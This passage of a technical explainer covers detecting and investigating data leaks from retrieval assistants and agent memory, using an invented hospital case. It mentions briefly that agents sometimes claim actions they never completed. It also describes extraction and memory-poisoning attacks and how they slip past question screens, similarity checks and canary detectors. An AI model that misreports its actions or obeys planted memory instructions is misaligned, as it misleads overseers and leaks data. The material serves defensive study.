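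AWS gives more attention to whether the history is genuine. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* describes AgentCore Memory, its memory service for agents, which keeps an append-only history. When the service consolidates memories, it marks outdated records as invalid and keeps them, so an investigator can recover what an entry said before. AWS warns that this history doesn't reveal a change that someone makes outside the normal process. For sensitive records it therefore recommends a keyed hash:

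t = HMAC(K, m)

Here *m* is the text of the memory, *K* is a secret key and *t* is the resulting fingerprint. The system stores *t* when it writes the memory and computes it again at each read. If the two values differ, the record has changed, though the hash can't identify who or what changed it or restore the original.

AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* puts central logging of memory events at the second of five maturity levels and keyed hashes on every read at the fourth. One common failure it lists is a log that captures memory events but triggers no alerts, so a team discovers the problem only when it reviews the incident.

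Leaks are harder to clean up in an append-only history because a record marked invalid still contains the leaked text. The hospital avoids this by erasing the text of M-553 from its log while keeping the record's identifiers, times and links.

Actual products record less than this. The main fields that Microsoft documents for Copilot's audit log cover the files and messages that Copilot accessed, their sensitivity labels, any policy that blocked access, and the agent and model versions. The log records prompts and answers only as identifiers. The documentation lists no field for chunks or index versions. It also lists none for memory operations, although Microsoft's memory guidance describes memory-enabled copilots as sending audit events for these. The list of fields isn't exhaustive, so an organisation should save a test memory and check what its own log records.

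### The gap in Copilot's audit log

A documented log field can still be empty. When Copilot reads a file for someone, the audit log should record the interaction and name the file. In July 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that the name was missing when Copilot summarised a file without linking to it in the answer. An investigator could still see that someone had used Copilot, but not which file it had read.

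Korman found the fault by chance while testing a product that relied on the log. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he concludes that ordinary users had probably triggered it too. He reported it to Microsoft on 4 July. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft later set 17 August as the date for a full fix. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman on 14 August that it did not plan to inform customers. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, another researcher, Michael Bargury, had publicly described the same problem in August 2024.

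*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes an independent test after the fix, in which the writer asked Copilot for a summary without a link and the audit record named the files. This is good evidence that the repair worked for that kind of request, but the repair can't restore the names missing from earlier records. For any period before 18 August 2025, a file's absence from Copilot's audit log is weak evidence that nobody read it through Copilot.

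Fixes to logging can also stop working. In September 2025 Datadog reported that four kinds of administrative action were missing from the logs of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. All four appeared when Datadog tested again in October, but it later found that two were not being logged consistently. An organisation that relies on such a log should test it regularly by asking the assistant about a harmless document in several ways and checking that each entry names the document.

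Comparing the audit log with a second record also helps. Office 365 for IT Pros found that the compliance copy of a Copilot conversation, which Microsoft keeps in the user's mailbox, contains the exchange and a list of the files consulted. If that list differs from the one in the audit log, at least one is wrong, but matching lists may still share an error because both come from the same product.

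### Full text, hashes or metadata

The hospital's investigator could have found out what the ward manager saw by reading the answer. But a full-text log of all such answers is itself a derived copy of everything the assistant has repeated, which is the argument against keeping one.

| What the log keeps | What it can prove later | What it can't prove | What a thief learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
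| Full text | The exact question and answer, including any paraphrase of a source | That the recipient read the answer | Everything users asked and were told |
| Keyed hashes of text | That a surviving copy is identical to the logged text | What the text said, if no copy survives | Which texts recur, unless the thief also has the key |
| Metadata only | Who retrieved which version of a chunk, when and under which label | What the user asked, or whether the answer repeated the chunk | Who consults which documents |

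Hashes work well for chunks because the original file usually survives. The investigator can hash version 6 of file P-1147 and confirm that it matches the record. Hashes are much less useful for answers, because someone has to produce an exact copy and a single changed character gives a different hash. The hashes need a secret key because many sensitive texts are short. Without one, anyone who obtained the log could hash every possible staff number until one matched.

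Zhang and colleagues include logs among the places where data leaks, giving the example of a travel agent that books a flight correctly while its logging system saves the customer's card number and security code in plain text. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues for keeping prompts out of general audit logs because an attacker who took over one administrator's account could harvest them all. Logging metadata also creates a legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that the other side in a lawsuit may demand the files that a log shows Copilot consulted.

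The invented hospital group gets 40,000 questions a day, so its 30-day log holds 1.2 million exchanges. It would have had to keep 74 days' worth, or nearly 3 million exchanges, to still have the text from 16 March on 29 May. Almost all of those exchanges would have been irrelevant to the leak, and it's hard to justify storing that much text about patients and staff for an occasional investigation.

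In an option that needs fewer resources, the system calculates how much of each retrieved chunk the assistant's answer repeats when it responds, and keeps this number with the metadata for 180 days. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar log of verbatim quotation. A high number for A-20417 would have shown that the ward manager received text from the file, but a low number would have been less conclusive because the answer might have paraphrased the file.

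Most organisations should probably keep a short-lived full-text log that few people can open, and keep metadata and source links much longer. Someone must also be able to suspend scheduled deletion as soon as a leak is suspected. In the hospital case, suspending it on 29 May preserves the answers since 29 April, including the one that U-2950 received. The group should also record who opens the full-text log, because it now holds at least two answers based on the leaked summary, even though the summary is gone.

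### How long products keep their records

These are the periods that vendors publish for records an investigator is likely to need.

| Record | Period |
|---|---|
| Copilot audit records | 180 days by default |
| Audit records for AI applications from other companies, through Microsoft's paid service | 180 days |
| SharePoint, OneDrive, Exchange and Entra ID records under Audit (Premium) | One year by default |
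| AgentCore Memory events | Set by the customer |
| ChatGPT's logs of deleted memories | Up to 30 days |

Microsoft's Premium service keeps records from some services, including SharePoint, for one year by default, and records from all others, including Copilot, for 180 days. Customers can extend the 180-day period, up to ten years with an additional licence. If someone investigates a SharePoint file after eight months, the records of people who opened it directly would still exist, but the records of those who read it through Copilot might not. Because Copilot's reads never appear as ordinary file accesses, the investigator could mistake the surviving log for a complete one.

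The text of Copilot conversations follows separate rules. Messages usually remain in storage after a user closes a chat. If the user deletes the chat and the organisation has a policy of retaining messages for a set period, Microsoft moves them to a holding folder. An automatic job removes them after the period ends, typically within one to seven days. An investigator may therefore still have access to a chat that the user can no longer see. Whether an older conversation was retained may depend on the app, because retention policies didn't consistently cover every Copilot app before June 2026, according to a Microsoft notice in itelio's *Microsoft Purview*.

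All these periods are product settings, and using the default doesn't prove that an organisation has met a legal duty to keep records. Korman raises this problem for companies that rely on Microsoft's audit log to comply with HIPAA, the American law on health information. For these companies, a log entry that was never written matters as much as one that has expired.

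## Detecting leaks through retrieval

In the invented hospital case, the retrieval log contained evidence of a leak by 16 March, but the group learned of it on 29 May from an employee's complaint. Automatic checks could have found it sooner. The table lists five such checks, in the order an operator would probably add them.

| Detector | Input | Test | Output | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
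| Permission replay | Retrieval log and the source system's permissions | Could this person open the file at the source? | A list of suspected leaks | Permissions that are wrong at the source |
| Question screening | The question | Does it seem meant to copy out the store? | Allow or reject | Ordinary-looking questions |
| Output comparison | The answer and the retrieved chunks | How much of the chunks recurs in the answer? | A similarity score | Whether the recipient was entitled to the text |
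| Coverage counting | Each person's retrievals across sessions | How much of the store has this person received? | A share of the store | Small leaks |
| Canary check | Marked chunks and the answer | Does a marker turn up in the answer? | An alarm | Paraphrase and single facts |

### Permission replay

In permission replay, a program checks, for each chunk in the retrieval log, whether the source system would let the recipient open the original file. If not, it reports a suspected leak, with the person, file and time.

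In the hospital case, a replay on the night of 16 March would have reported both chunks that the assistant retrieved for the ward manager, because only the personnel department could open the source file. The group could then have deleted the assistant's summary on 17 March, four weeks before any of the ward manager's colleagues received an answer based on it.

The replay is manageable. At five chunks per question, the log gains 200,000 entries a day, many of which repeat the same person and file. A nightly comparison of every document's label with its source permissions is smaller still, at 50,000 documents, and would have found the fault on 2 March, before any question retrieved text from the folder. The comparison finds only exposures, so the replay is still needed to find the people who may have received something. Either check will repeat the sync's mistake and miss the fault if it uses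 the same faulty code to calculate inherited permissions.

Since permissions change, the replay should run soon after the retrieval or use the source system's permission history. The hospital could still run the replay on 29 May because it hadn't changed the folder's source permissions between March and May, and the earliest relevant entries, then 88 days old, would still be in the metadata log.

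If someone mistakenly gives all staff access to a folder at the source, the replay will not detect the error. It will also not flag a doctor who uses her access to look up her neighbour.

Researchers have studied attacks far more than ways to trace and repair faults in stored documents. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 64 papers mainly about attacks and four mainly about the integrity, provenance and repair of stored documents. The case for permission replay therefore relies more on reasoning like that above than on published tests.

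### Screening questions for intent

A question screen is usually a language model that reads each question before retrieval and rejects those that seem intended to copy the store's contents. In the LeakDojo experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested such a screen on a system that answered questions from financial texts. Without the screen, the PoR attack obtained 48.7% of the maximum number of chunks its questions could retrieve. The screen reduced that to 0.2%. It also reduced leakage to below 1% for four of the other five attacks and to 2.0% for the fifth, RAG-Thief.

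The screen did well because most of these attacks openly tell the model to repeat its passages. When Zhang and colleagues disguised this instruction as a harmless task, leakage rose to as much as 59.6% with the screen on.

Qi and colleagues explain that screens are weak because they rely on a question's wording to reveal its purpose. In their benchmark, the screen blocked most attacks but failed against IKEA, which asks ordinary-looking questions. Zhang and colleagues' screen, however, reduced IKEA's leakage from 13.6% to 0.3%. Their screen may have been stricter, which would also make it more likely to reject harmless questions.

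Refusals built into a model have the same weakness. In *Connect the Dots*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked four stores of 1,000 documents each through GPT-4o-mini, which has built-in safeguards. The RAG-Thief attack obtained nothing, but the team's own attack, which uses natural questions, retrieved between 46.5% and 79.9% of each store.

How well a screen works depends on its true-positive rate, the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless questions it flags. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) measured both rates for three open-source tools, using 11,000 prompts that extract an assistant's own instructions and 1,000 harmless ones. The classifier in LLM Guard flagged 99.9% of the attacks but also 12.7% of the harmless prompts. The classifier in Vigil, at the stricter of two settings, flagged 96.8% of the attacks and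 1.4% of the harmless prompts. These rates are only a rough guide to detecting document leaks, because extracting an assistant's documents is a different task from extracting its instructions. Gakh and Bahsi also found that an attacker could mislead the screening model in the third tool, Rebuff, even when that model was GPT-4o.

Low similarity scores between questions and retrieved passages can also be a warning sign. On the medical collection in Qi and colleagues' benchmark, scores clustered around 0.2 for the DGEA attack and 0.4 for IKEA. Discarding every passage below 0.5 stopped nearly all extraction, but it also removed many passages that honest users needed. An operator could instead leave retrieval unchanged and review accounts whose questions keep scoring low. The operator would have to base the cut-off on their own traffic, since scores depend on the embedding model.

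### Comparing answers with the retrieved text

An output check compares the answer with the passages behind it. The one that Zhang and colleagues tested uses ROUGE-L, which relies on the same longest shared sequence of words as LeakDojo's trigger rate. If that sequence has *L* words, the answer has *a* words and the retrieved text has *c* words, the score is:

F1 = 2L / (a + c)

The system blocks any answer that scores above 0.5. With both this check and the question screen running, the disguised attacks still leaked up to 30.0%.

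Suppose the hospital's assistant retrieves five chunks of 200 words each, and its 200-word answer copies one of them completely. Compared with all 1,000 retrieved words, the answer scores 400/1,200, or 0.33, and passes. Compared with the copied chunk alone, it scores 1, so the check should compare the answer with each chunk separately. Even then, short leaks can pass. If a 60-word answer copies one 25-word sentence about an employee's disciplinary hearing, it scores only about 50/260, or 0.19, against the chunk, though that sentence may be the most damaging in the file.

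Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a good answer is supposed to draw on the retrieved text. In *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that similarity alone can't separate proper use from disclosure. An attacker can get past a check that compares words by having the model reword the text. Comparing meaning fails too, because a legitimate answer and a leaked one can both closely match the same source. Xie and colleagues argue that the difference lies in the user's intent.

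They are right about similarity, but a leak doesn't depend on intent, and the ward manager had no right to the personnel file. Similarity scores become more useful once permission replay has identified a recipient who wasn't entitled to a chunk. An investigator can then use them to estimate how much of the text that person received.

### Counting what each person has seen

Someone who copies a store through many innocent-looking questions may pass every check on single questions and answers. The retrieval log can still reveal how much that person has received in total. Yao and colleagues define an attacker's goal as the share of the store retrieved over *B* questions, and an operator can calculate the same quantity for every user:

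coverage = |D_k(q₁) ∪ D_k(q₂) ∪ … ∪ D_k(q_B)| / |D|

Here *D_k(q)* is the set of *k* items that the system retrieved for question *q*, and |*D*| is the number of items in the store. The union counts each item once, however often the system retrieved it. An attacker has to guess this number because the system doesn't reveal which items it retrieved, but the operator can read it from the log.

With 1,000 questions and ten documents retrieved per question, Yao and colleagues' attack covered 66.8% of a 1,000-document store on average, while IKEA covered 46.1%. Retrieving more documents per question (a larger *k*) speeds up the copying. On a collection of coronavirus research, coverage after 1,000 questions rose from about 28% with five documents to above 60% with twenty.

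These percentages would be a poor guide for setting an alarm in a larger store. Suppose two users of the invented hospital assistant each ask 600 questions in a month. Suppose also that each of the 50,000 documents is a single chunk. At five chunks per question, each user receives 3,000 chunks, counting repeats.

| Invented user | Different chunks received | Coverage of the store | Different chunks as a share of all received |
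|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist who often needs the same guidance | 450 | 0.9% | 15% |
| An account copying the store | 1,800 | 3.6% | 60% |

An alarm that goes off when a user has retrieved half the store would never be triggered, because 600 questions can retrieve at most 6% of it. The operator should compare users with colleagues in similar jobs and calculate coverage separately for each sensitive collection. If the personnel collection held 1,000 documents, someone who had copied all of it would have seen only 2% of the store.

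The ratio in the last column helps detect some attacks. Qi and colleagues score attacks by the same ratio, which averaged 60.9% for DGEA but only 24.5% for IKEA. An honest user with varied work could easily reach IKEA's level.

Honest users ask questions that range widely across a store. Ratnakar, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Retrieval to Cover Them All*, studied sessions of related questions over 6,221 business support articles. A single retrieval covered only 41% of what a user needed in a session, because the questions concerned distant parts of the store. Reorganising the store raised this to 58% and reduced the store to 20% of its original size. An operator who did the same would have to measure normal coverage again, because both the number of items per question and the size of the store would change.

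An attacker may also target a single document. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes a way to find out, with a handful of questions, whether a particular document is in a store. The document's presence alone can be sensitive, for instance if it is a patient's record. As a defence, the paper suggests watching for repeated retrieval of the same document within a short period, then asking the user to prove their identity again or temporarily refusing to answer. The paper calls this defence incomplete. A nurse checking several points in one guideline would also produce a similar retrieval pattern.

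Coverage counting wouldn't have found the hospital leak. The ward manager received two chunks, or 0.004% of the store.

### How CanaryRAG works

A canary is a unique, meaningless string added to text so that finding it elsewhere shows the text was copied. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, part of an industry framework for AI governance, recommends placing canaries in data sent to an outside company's model and watching for them where they don't belong. CanaryRAG, published by Xie and colleagues in April 2026, looks for them in the assistant's own answers.

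CanaryRAG takes its name from a software security technique in which a program places a random value beside protected memory. If the value changes, something has written where it shouldn't. CanaryRAG applies this idea to retrieved text in three steps.

After retrieval, the software adds random strings, called canaries, to the chunks as it assembles the prompt, leaving the stored documents unchanged. Answering a normal question doesn't require these strings, but a model that copies a passage will tend to copy them too. Xie and colleagues place them at the beginnings of sentences. The system detected 94.1% of attacks designed to evade it when the canaries were inside the chunks and 88.4% when they were only between chunks.

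The software then checks the answer as the model writes it. It holds the output in short buffers, *B₁*, *B₂* and so on, each long enough to contain a whole canary. Since a canary may begin in one buffer and end in the next, it examines them in overlapping pairs:

Wᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ‖ Bᵢ

The sign ‖ means that the software joins the two buffers. If the pair contains a canary, the software stops the answer. Otherwise, it sends *Bᵢ₋₁* to the user and checks the next pair.

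An attacker who knows about the canaries can order the model to omit or disguise them. CanaryRAG therefore runs a test alongside the real answer. It gives a small model the user's question, one of the marked chunks, and an instruction to reproduce the chunk, so the canaries should appear in the output. If too many are missing, the user's question probably contained an order to suppress them, and CanaryRAG raises an alarm.

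Xie and colleagues tested CanaryRAG on three RAG agents with 500 chunks each, drawn from medical conversations, Wikipedia and biomedical questions. They ran two extraction attacks, PoR and RAG-Thief, with up to 1,500 attempts per attack. Without protection, the attacks recovered between 49.6% and 97.4% of the chunks. With CanaryRAG, they recovered between 0.2% and 8.8%, even though the researchers let each attack continue after it set off alarms.

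They measured detection rates on the medical agent only.

| Attack | Detected without the test run | Detected with it |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to evade the canaries | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Attacker tries to suppress the canaries | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Attacker disguises the output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

The test run adds little protection against an ordinary attack but a lot against an attacker who knows about the defence. It contributes to a total computation 1.9 times that of an unprotected system, but users wait hardly any longer because both runs happen at once. The false-positive rate was 0.13% on the medical agent, 0.08% on the Wikipedia agent and 0.15% on the biomedical one.

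Those false-positive rates come from research question sets. Hospital staff may have good reason to ask for the exact wording of a dosing rule, and an accurate quotation could include a canary. Xie and colleagues assume that legitimate quotations are mostly from public texts, which doesn't hold inside an organisation. All three agents also ran models with only three to eight billion parameters, so an operator with a larger model would need to repeat the tests.

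The more basic limit is that CanaryRAG targets bulk reconstruction of a store. Xie and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee the privacy of any single fact, and they leave attacks through harmless-looking questions outside its scope. They argue that paraphrases are of little use to a thief because they lose detail and may contain errors. That argument is reasonable for a technical manual or a novel, but much weaker for a personnel file, where one reworded sentence can be enough to disclose the sensitive information. If the ward manager's answer paraphrased the file, CanaryRAG would probably have let it through.

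### An earlier test in which canaries failed

Canary checks don't always work this well. Gakh and Bahsi also tested the canary checks in Vigil and Rebuff, which protect an assistant's instructions rather than its documents. They first confirmed that each of their 11,000 attacking prompts made an assistant running GPT-3.5 reveal those instructions. With default settings, Vigil's check detected none of the leaks. Rebuff's detected at most 1% of leaks in any of the eleven classes of attack.

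Both tools put the canary in front of the instructions. When the model repeated its instructions, it left the canary out, probably because it didn't treat the string as part of them. Moving Vigil's canary between two sentences didn't help. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model ignored it because the punctuation around it made it look like a programmer's comment. They then added a sentence to Rebuff's version telling the model to include the canary if anyone asked for its instructions. Detection rose to between 41% and 94%, depending on the class of attack.

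CanaryRAG detected 98.2% of ordinary attacks even without its test run, so the test run doesn't explain the difference. The form and position of the canaries may explain it, but the two studies also used different models and protected different kinds of text. Operators who install a canary check should test it by having the assistant copy out a harmless marked document, and repeat the test after every model change. Otherwise, a lack of alarms may only mean that the model omits the canaries from its output.

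### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that 20 of the invented hospital assistant's 40,000 daily questions are attacks. With a true-positive rate of 94% and a false-positive rate of 0.15%, close to CanaryRAG's weakest results, the daily alarms are:

- real: 0.94 × 20 ≈ 19
- false: 0.0015 × 39,980 ≈ 60

About one alarm in four is real. The same calculation for the question screens that Gakh and Bahsi tested gives much worse results.

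| Detector | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard's classifier | 20 | 5,077 | 1 in 255 |
| Vigil's classifier, stricter setting | 19 | 560 | 1 in 30 |
| CanaryRAG | 19 | 60 | 1 in 4 |

The table assumes that each tool's published rates would hold at the hospital, where the attacks and the harmless questions would differ from those in the published tests. The figure of 20 attacks a day is also a guess. If there were only two a day, about one in 33 CanaryRAG alarms would be real.

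One person could review 79 alarms a day, but nobody could properly review 5,000. Xie and colleagues suggest blocking a user only after several alarms within a set number of questions. If each harmless question has a probability *p* of causing a false alarm, the probability of at least *k* false alarms in *W* questions is:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(W, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(W−i), summed from i = k to W

*C(W, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* questions out of *W*. For three alarms in 20 questions, with *p* at 0.15%, the result is about four in a million. The hospital's 40,000 daily questions form 2,000 groups of 20, so this rule would wrongly block someone about once every four months.

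That estimate assumes that false alarms are independent, and they may not be. A pharmacist who regularly asks for exact wording could cause three in one morning. The rule also works only if the attacks come from the same account. If one account sends all 20, it will almost certainly reach three alarms, but if 20 accounts send one each, none of them will. Someone who wants a single record may need only one question, so staff should still review single alarms for sensitive collections such as personnel files.

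## Detecting leaks through agent memory

In the invented hospital case, a nightly permission replay would have caught the ward manager's retrieval but missed the three later times the assistant used the summary of the personnel file, M-553, to answer someone on Ward 7. The replay relies on a source file's permissions, but a memory has only the scope the assistant gave it. All three recipients belonged to the team, so their reads were within scope. The reads came 29, 56 and 74 days after the assistant wrote the summary.

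Other retrieval checks also work poorly here. Comparing the answers with stored text would match them to the summary, which may share few words with the file. Coverage counting would miss colleagues who each received only one entry. A canary in the file might not have survived the summarising, because a summary can drop a meaningless code and keep the confidential fact next to it. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted random codes in 500 chat histories and then asked an agent running Gemma 3 12B for them. The agent revealed 73% of the codes when its memory held users' messages in full, and 29% when it held only key facts.

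### Checking ownership at every read

A memory needs an access rule, and the safest default is to inherit the restrictions of everything it came from. If the assistant derived memory *m* from sources *s₁* to *sₙ*, then:

scope(m) ⊆ readers(s₁) ∩ readers(s₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(sₙ)

Only people who may read all of a memory's sources may read the memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, applies this principle to writes, requiring that a write to a shared store keep or narrow the scope and never silently widen it.

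Summary M-553 came from file P-1147, which only the personnel department may read. If nobody on Ward 7 works in personnel, nobody there was allowed to read the summary, and the assistant should not have saved it there. Whether a check would have detected this error depends on where it looks up who may read the summary.

| Where the check finds the permitted readers (invented case) | 14 April, U-1764 | 11 May, U-2950 | 29 May, U-3078 |
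|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the index label, saved with the memory on 16 March | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The current index label, through the memory's source link | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| The source system's own permissions, through the source link | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A copy of the faulty "all staff" label would have kept giving everyone access, even after the sync of 20 April. Only the check against the source system blocks all three reads. If a lookup at every read is too slow, the operator can run the same check overnight on the log of memory reads. The overnight check would have raised an alarm on the night of 14 April, 45 days before the complaint but after U-1764 had received the answer.

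Normally, only the people who took part in a conversation may read a memory that came from it. It is harder to decide who may read a merged memory, because its sources may have no reader in common.

Inherited restrictions can also be too strict. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026), a benchmark for agents that several users share, gives the example of an employee who is unavailable from 10 to 11 because of a medical appointment. Someone scheduling a meeting needs to know the time but not the reason. A memory that inherits the appointment's restrictions hides both, and staff who find this obstructive will want to turn off the check. It is better to let someone with authority over the source release the harmless part as a separate entry, and to log who released it.

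Software may fail to copy a memory's access restrictions to the facts it extracts from that memory. *Entity-Collision* (2026) reports such a fault in one memory system. A user, Alice, writes that she is meeting Mallory at 3pm. A background process extracts this as a fact and stores it with a blank owner field, so the software treats it as system memory, which anyone may read. The developers caught the fault before it exposed any outside user's data, and fixed it with one line that copies the owner from the original memory. They also added a test that processes Alice's and Bob's notes in one batch and checks that each fact keeps its owner. An investigator can look for the same fault by listing entries without an owner and checking whether their sources had one.

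The check must cover every way of reading an entry. In the earlier test of a shared-memory service, for example, requests by identifier always returned the forbidden entry. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, written partly by staff of the company behind the service, traces the fault to a request handler that identified the calling agent but didn't use the result. The handler kept different customers apart but didn't enforce the limits between one customer's teams and agents. The company fixed this during the study.

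Where the check happens seems to matter less. Lin and colleagues describe experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which invented users shared a pooled memory and searches returned other users' entries. Giving each user a separate store, filtering by owner during the search, or checking the owner of each returned entry could block this. Any of these would also stop the MEXTRA attack described earlier, but the agent could no longer use worked examples from other users.

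Microsoft advises against relying on instructions to the model to keep users' memories separate. Gupta and colleagues' findings support this advice, since even the strongest models they tested did not reliably limit information to the users entitled to see it.

### Checks at the moment of writing

Some information should not enter memory, no matter who owns it. When a new entry is written, a check examines its source, its topic, and whether it contains instructions for the agent.

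Microsoft recommends confirming that the writer has the authority to save the entry and that the user wants it saved. It warns against saving memories automatically from untrusted sources. Even a trusted source can be unexpected, such as a personnel file behind an entry in a ward's team memory. A rule that holds such entries for review would have stopped M-553 despite the wrong access label, because it depends on the file's collection.

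Microsoft's example policy for what an agent may remember blocks passwords and other credentials, payment data and government identity numbers. It lets the system save details of health, race, religion or politics only if the user has stated them, and forbids inferring them. Simulations by Kaneko and colleagues showed that telling the summarising model to follow such a rule may not be enough, so a separate program should compare each sensitive entry with the user's own messages. Software can match card numbers by their fixed format, but recognising a health detail usually takes a model, which will make mistakes, and Microsoft gives no error rates.

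An agent's memory can hold instructions as well as preferences, such as a user's liking for short answers. If an attacker plants a note that every budget email should also go to an outside auditor, the agent will send data out each time it follows the note. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) attributes the success of such planted entries to the lack of rules about what agents may save. It proposes a policy for saving memories and a second screen when the agent retrieves them, and reports that the two together greatly reduced the success of its own attack while the agent stayed useful. The second screen is useful because an entry can look harmless until a particular task makes it relevant.

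Finding a planted instruction in an agent's memory doesn't prove a leak. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned memories, follows an entry through several stages and requires separate evidence for each. The memory accepts the entry and keeps it, a later session retrieves it with the harmful part intact, and the agent treats it as a reason to disclose information and then does so. In one scenario, the assistant must ask for confirmation before naming people to an outside partner, and the stored entry leads it to skip that step. The benchmark counts this as disclosure only if the service used to send the names has a record of sending them. A local note or the agent's own claim to have sent them doesn't count. Investigators should apply the same standard, because agents sometimes report actions they never completed.

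### When one user's memory changes another user's answer

Memories can mix between users even when none of them is attacking the system. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *No Attacker Needed*, using two shared systems running GPT-4o. One answers questions about hospital databases and keeps a common memory of past tasks. The other works in a Slack workspace and keeps everyone's conversation history.

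In one example, a user tells the hospital agent that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent stores this definition. Another user, who means the calendar year, then asks how many patients came last year and gets the wrong number, with no sign of an error.

Yang and colleagues wrote a set of such conventions by hand, paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent solved correctly without it, and ran each pair three times. With the convention in the shared store, the result was wrong in 59.6% and 70.7% of runs on the two hospital databases and in 57.4% on Slack. They then had a model rewrite each interaction before saving it, keeping the facts and the task but removing personal conventions. If the model couldn't separate them, the system saved nothing. This reduced the error rate to 6% on Slack but only to 33% on the second hospital database. The hospital agent also saves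 the code it wrote for earlier tasks, which is harder to clean than conversation.

These results show that a shared memory readily carries one user's information into another's task, and it could carry a confidential fact in the same way. The figures don't estimate how often mixing happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose conventions likely to cause errors. They also count wrong answers, such as those caused by applying one user's definition of "last year" to another user's question, rather than disclosures of confidential information.

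An investigator can also use their method to find out whether an entry influenced an answer, by asking the same question several times with the entry in the store and several times without it. Repetition matters because a model's answers vary by chance.

Gupta and colleagues come closer to measuring disclosure. Their 265 scenarios cover workplace decisions in fields such as healthcare and aviation. Each fact has separate labels for whether the task needs it and which users may know it, so a fact can be necessary for the task but still off limits to some users. They find that giving agents a memory made them better at leaving out facts the task didn't need, but also made them share more information with users who shouldn't have it. Dividing data between separate agents reduced both problems, largely because the agents shared less of everything, including what the task needed.

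In 80.6% of cases, human annotators agreed with the labels for who may know a fact. Because they did not always agree, someone who knows the workplace may need to decide whether an alarm about a colleague's memory is correct.

### A memory read followed by an outward message

An agent that can send email may send a stored memory outside the organisation. If it reads memory through a tool, its log will show the read and then the message. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested whether this sequence can reveal attacks. The study first appeared in June 2026 as *Forensic Trajectory Signatures*. The latest version withdraws an earlier recommendation to use the sequence as a first filter for alarms.

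In the attacks, a document plants an instruction that the agent saves to memory. In a later session, the agent reads the instruction and emails an outsider. The attack succeeded in 1,919 of Leong's 2,520 attacked runs, which comprised 40 for each combination of nine models and seven defence settings. A classifier received only the names, order and number of tool calls in the final session, without message text or recipients.

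The classifier scored an AUC of 0.99, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen successful attack above a randomly chosen failed one 99% of the time. The score fell to 0.907 when Leong kept related runs from appearing in both the training and test data. A single rule, that a memory read came before an email, scored 0.956 without the other features.

Every run in that test was under attack, so the scores don't show how the detector handles ordinary tasks. Leong tested those separately, using tasks such as looking up a deadline and emailing it to the team.

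| Honest sessions | Test applied | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent could choose whether to read memory | Classifier | 514 of 2,080 (24.7%) |
| Agent had to read memory first | Classifier | 1,199 of 2,080 (57.6%) |
| Agent emailed a client, supplier or auditor | Memory read first, and recipient outside the organisation | 58 of 129 (45.0%) |

The classifier flagged every honest session in which a memory read preceded an email, and none of the other honest sessions. People want an assistant with a memory to recall things and send them, but in a list of tool calls this looks the same as theft. Adding the recipient's address doesn't solve the problem, as the last row shows. If 1% of sessions were attacks, only about one alarm in 26 would be real, even at the lower of the classifier's two false-positive rates.

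The false-positive rate also depends on the model and the memory tool. Some Claude and Gemini models habitually read memory before sending, which produced rates of 76 to 100%. GPT-4.1 never read memory first when it had to look up facts by exact name, but it did in 82.5% of honest sessions when it could search by meaning. Changing the search tool could therefore greatly increase the number of alarms with no change in risk.

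The sequence is more useful once someone suspects a message. In eight groups of tests where the agent could obtain the planted instruction only through a logged memory tool, a read came first in all 289 successful attacks. An investigator with a suspicious email can list the memories that the agent read earlier in that session. The log needs to include what each read returned, because a read may not return the instruction. In one test where the instruction wasn't initially in memory, 15 of 108 sessions logged an attempt to read a stored value, and 14 of those attempts did not return the instruction.

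Some systems put memories into the prompt automatically, as Claude did with its daily summary, so the agent makes no tool call to log. Leong compared this design with one in which the agent searches memory itself, using GPT-4.1. The log showed a read of the planted entry in all 80 successful attacks when the agent searched memory, and in none of 141 when the software supplied the entry. These attacks used only twelve distinct scenarios, but the missing tool call explains the difference. Operators can record these reads by logging each automatic insertion as an event, which Leong notes standard monitoring tools already support.

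None of this would have caught M-553. The assistant read the summary and answered a colleague, and no message left the hospital.

### Testing whether a deletion worked

RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory that an organisation no longer needs. To check a deletion, a tester asks the assistant questions that it could answer only if it still had the information. The tester should also ask these questions before the deletion, because a question that didn't reveal the information then can't be used to confirm that it was deleted.

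Chen and colleagues use three measures. Personalization recall is the share of questions about a user that the agent answers correctly from memory. The adversarial extraction rate is the share of planted codes that appear word for word in its answers to someone trying to obtain them. The forgetting residue is the extraction rate after a deletion, which they calculate separately for original records and summaries:

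worst residue = max(residue in originals, residue in summaries)

With these they compared five ways of handling a request to forget, in agents that kept summaries of key facts.

| Deletion mode | What happens to the summaries | Worst residue, Gemma 3 12B | Worst residue, GPT-4o-mini |
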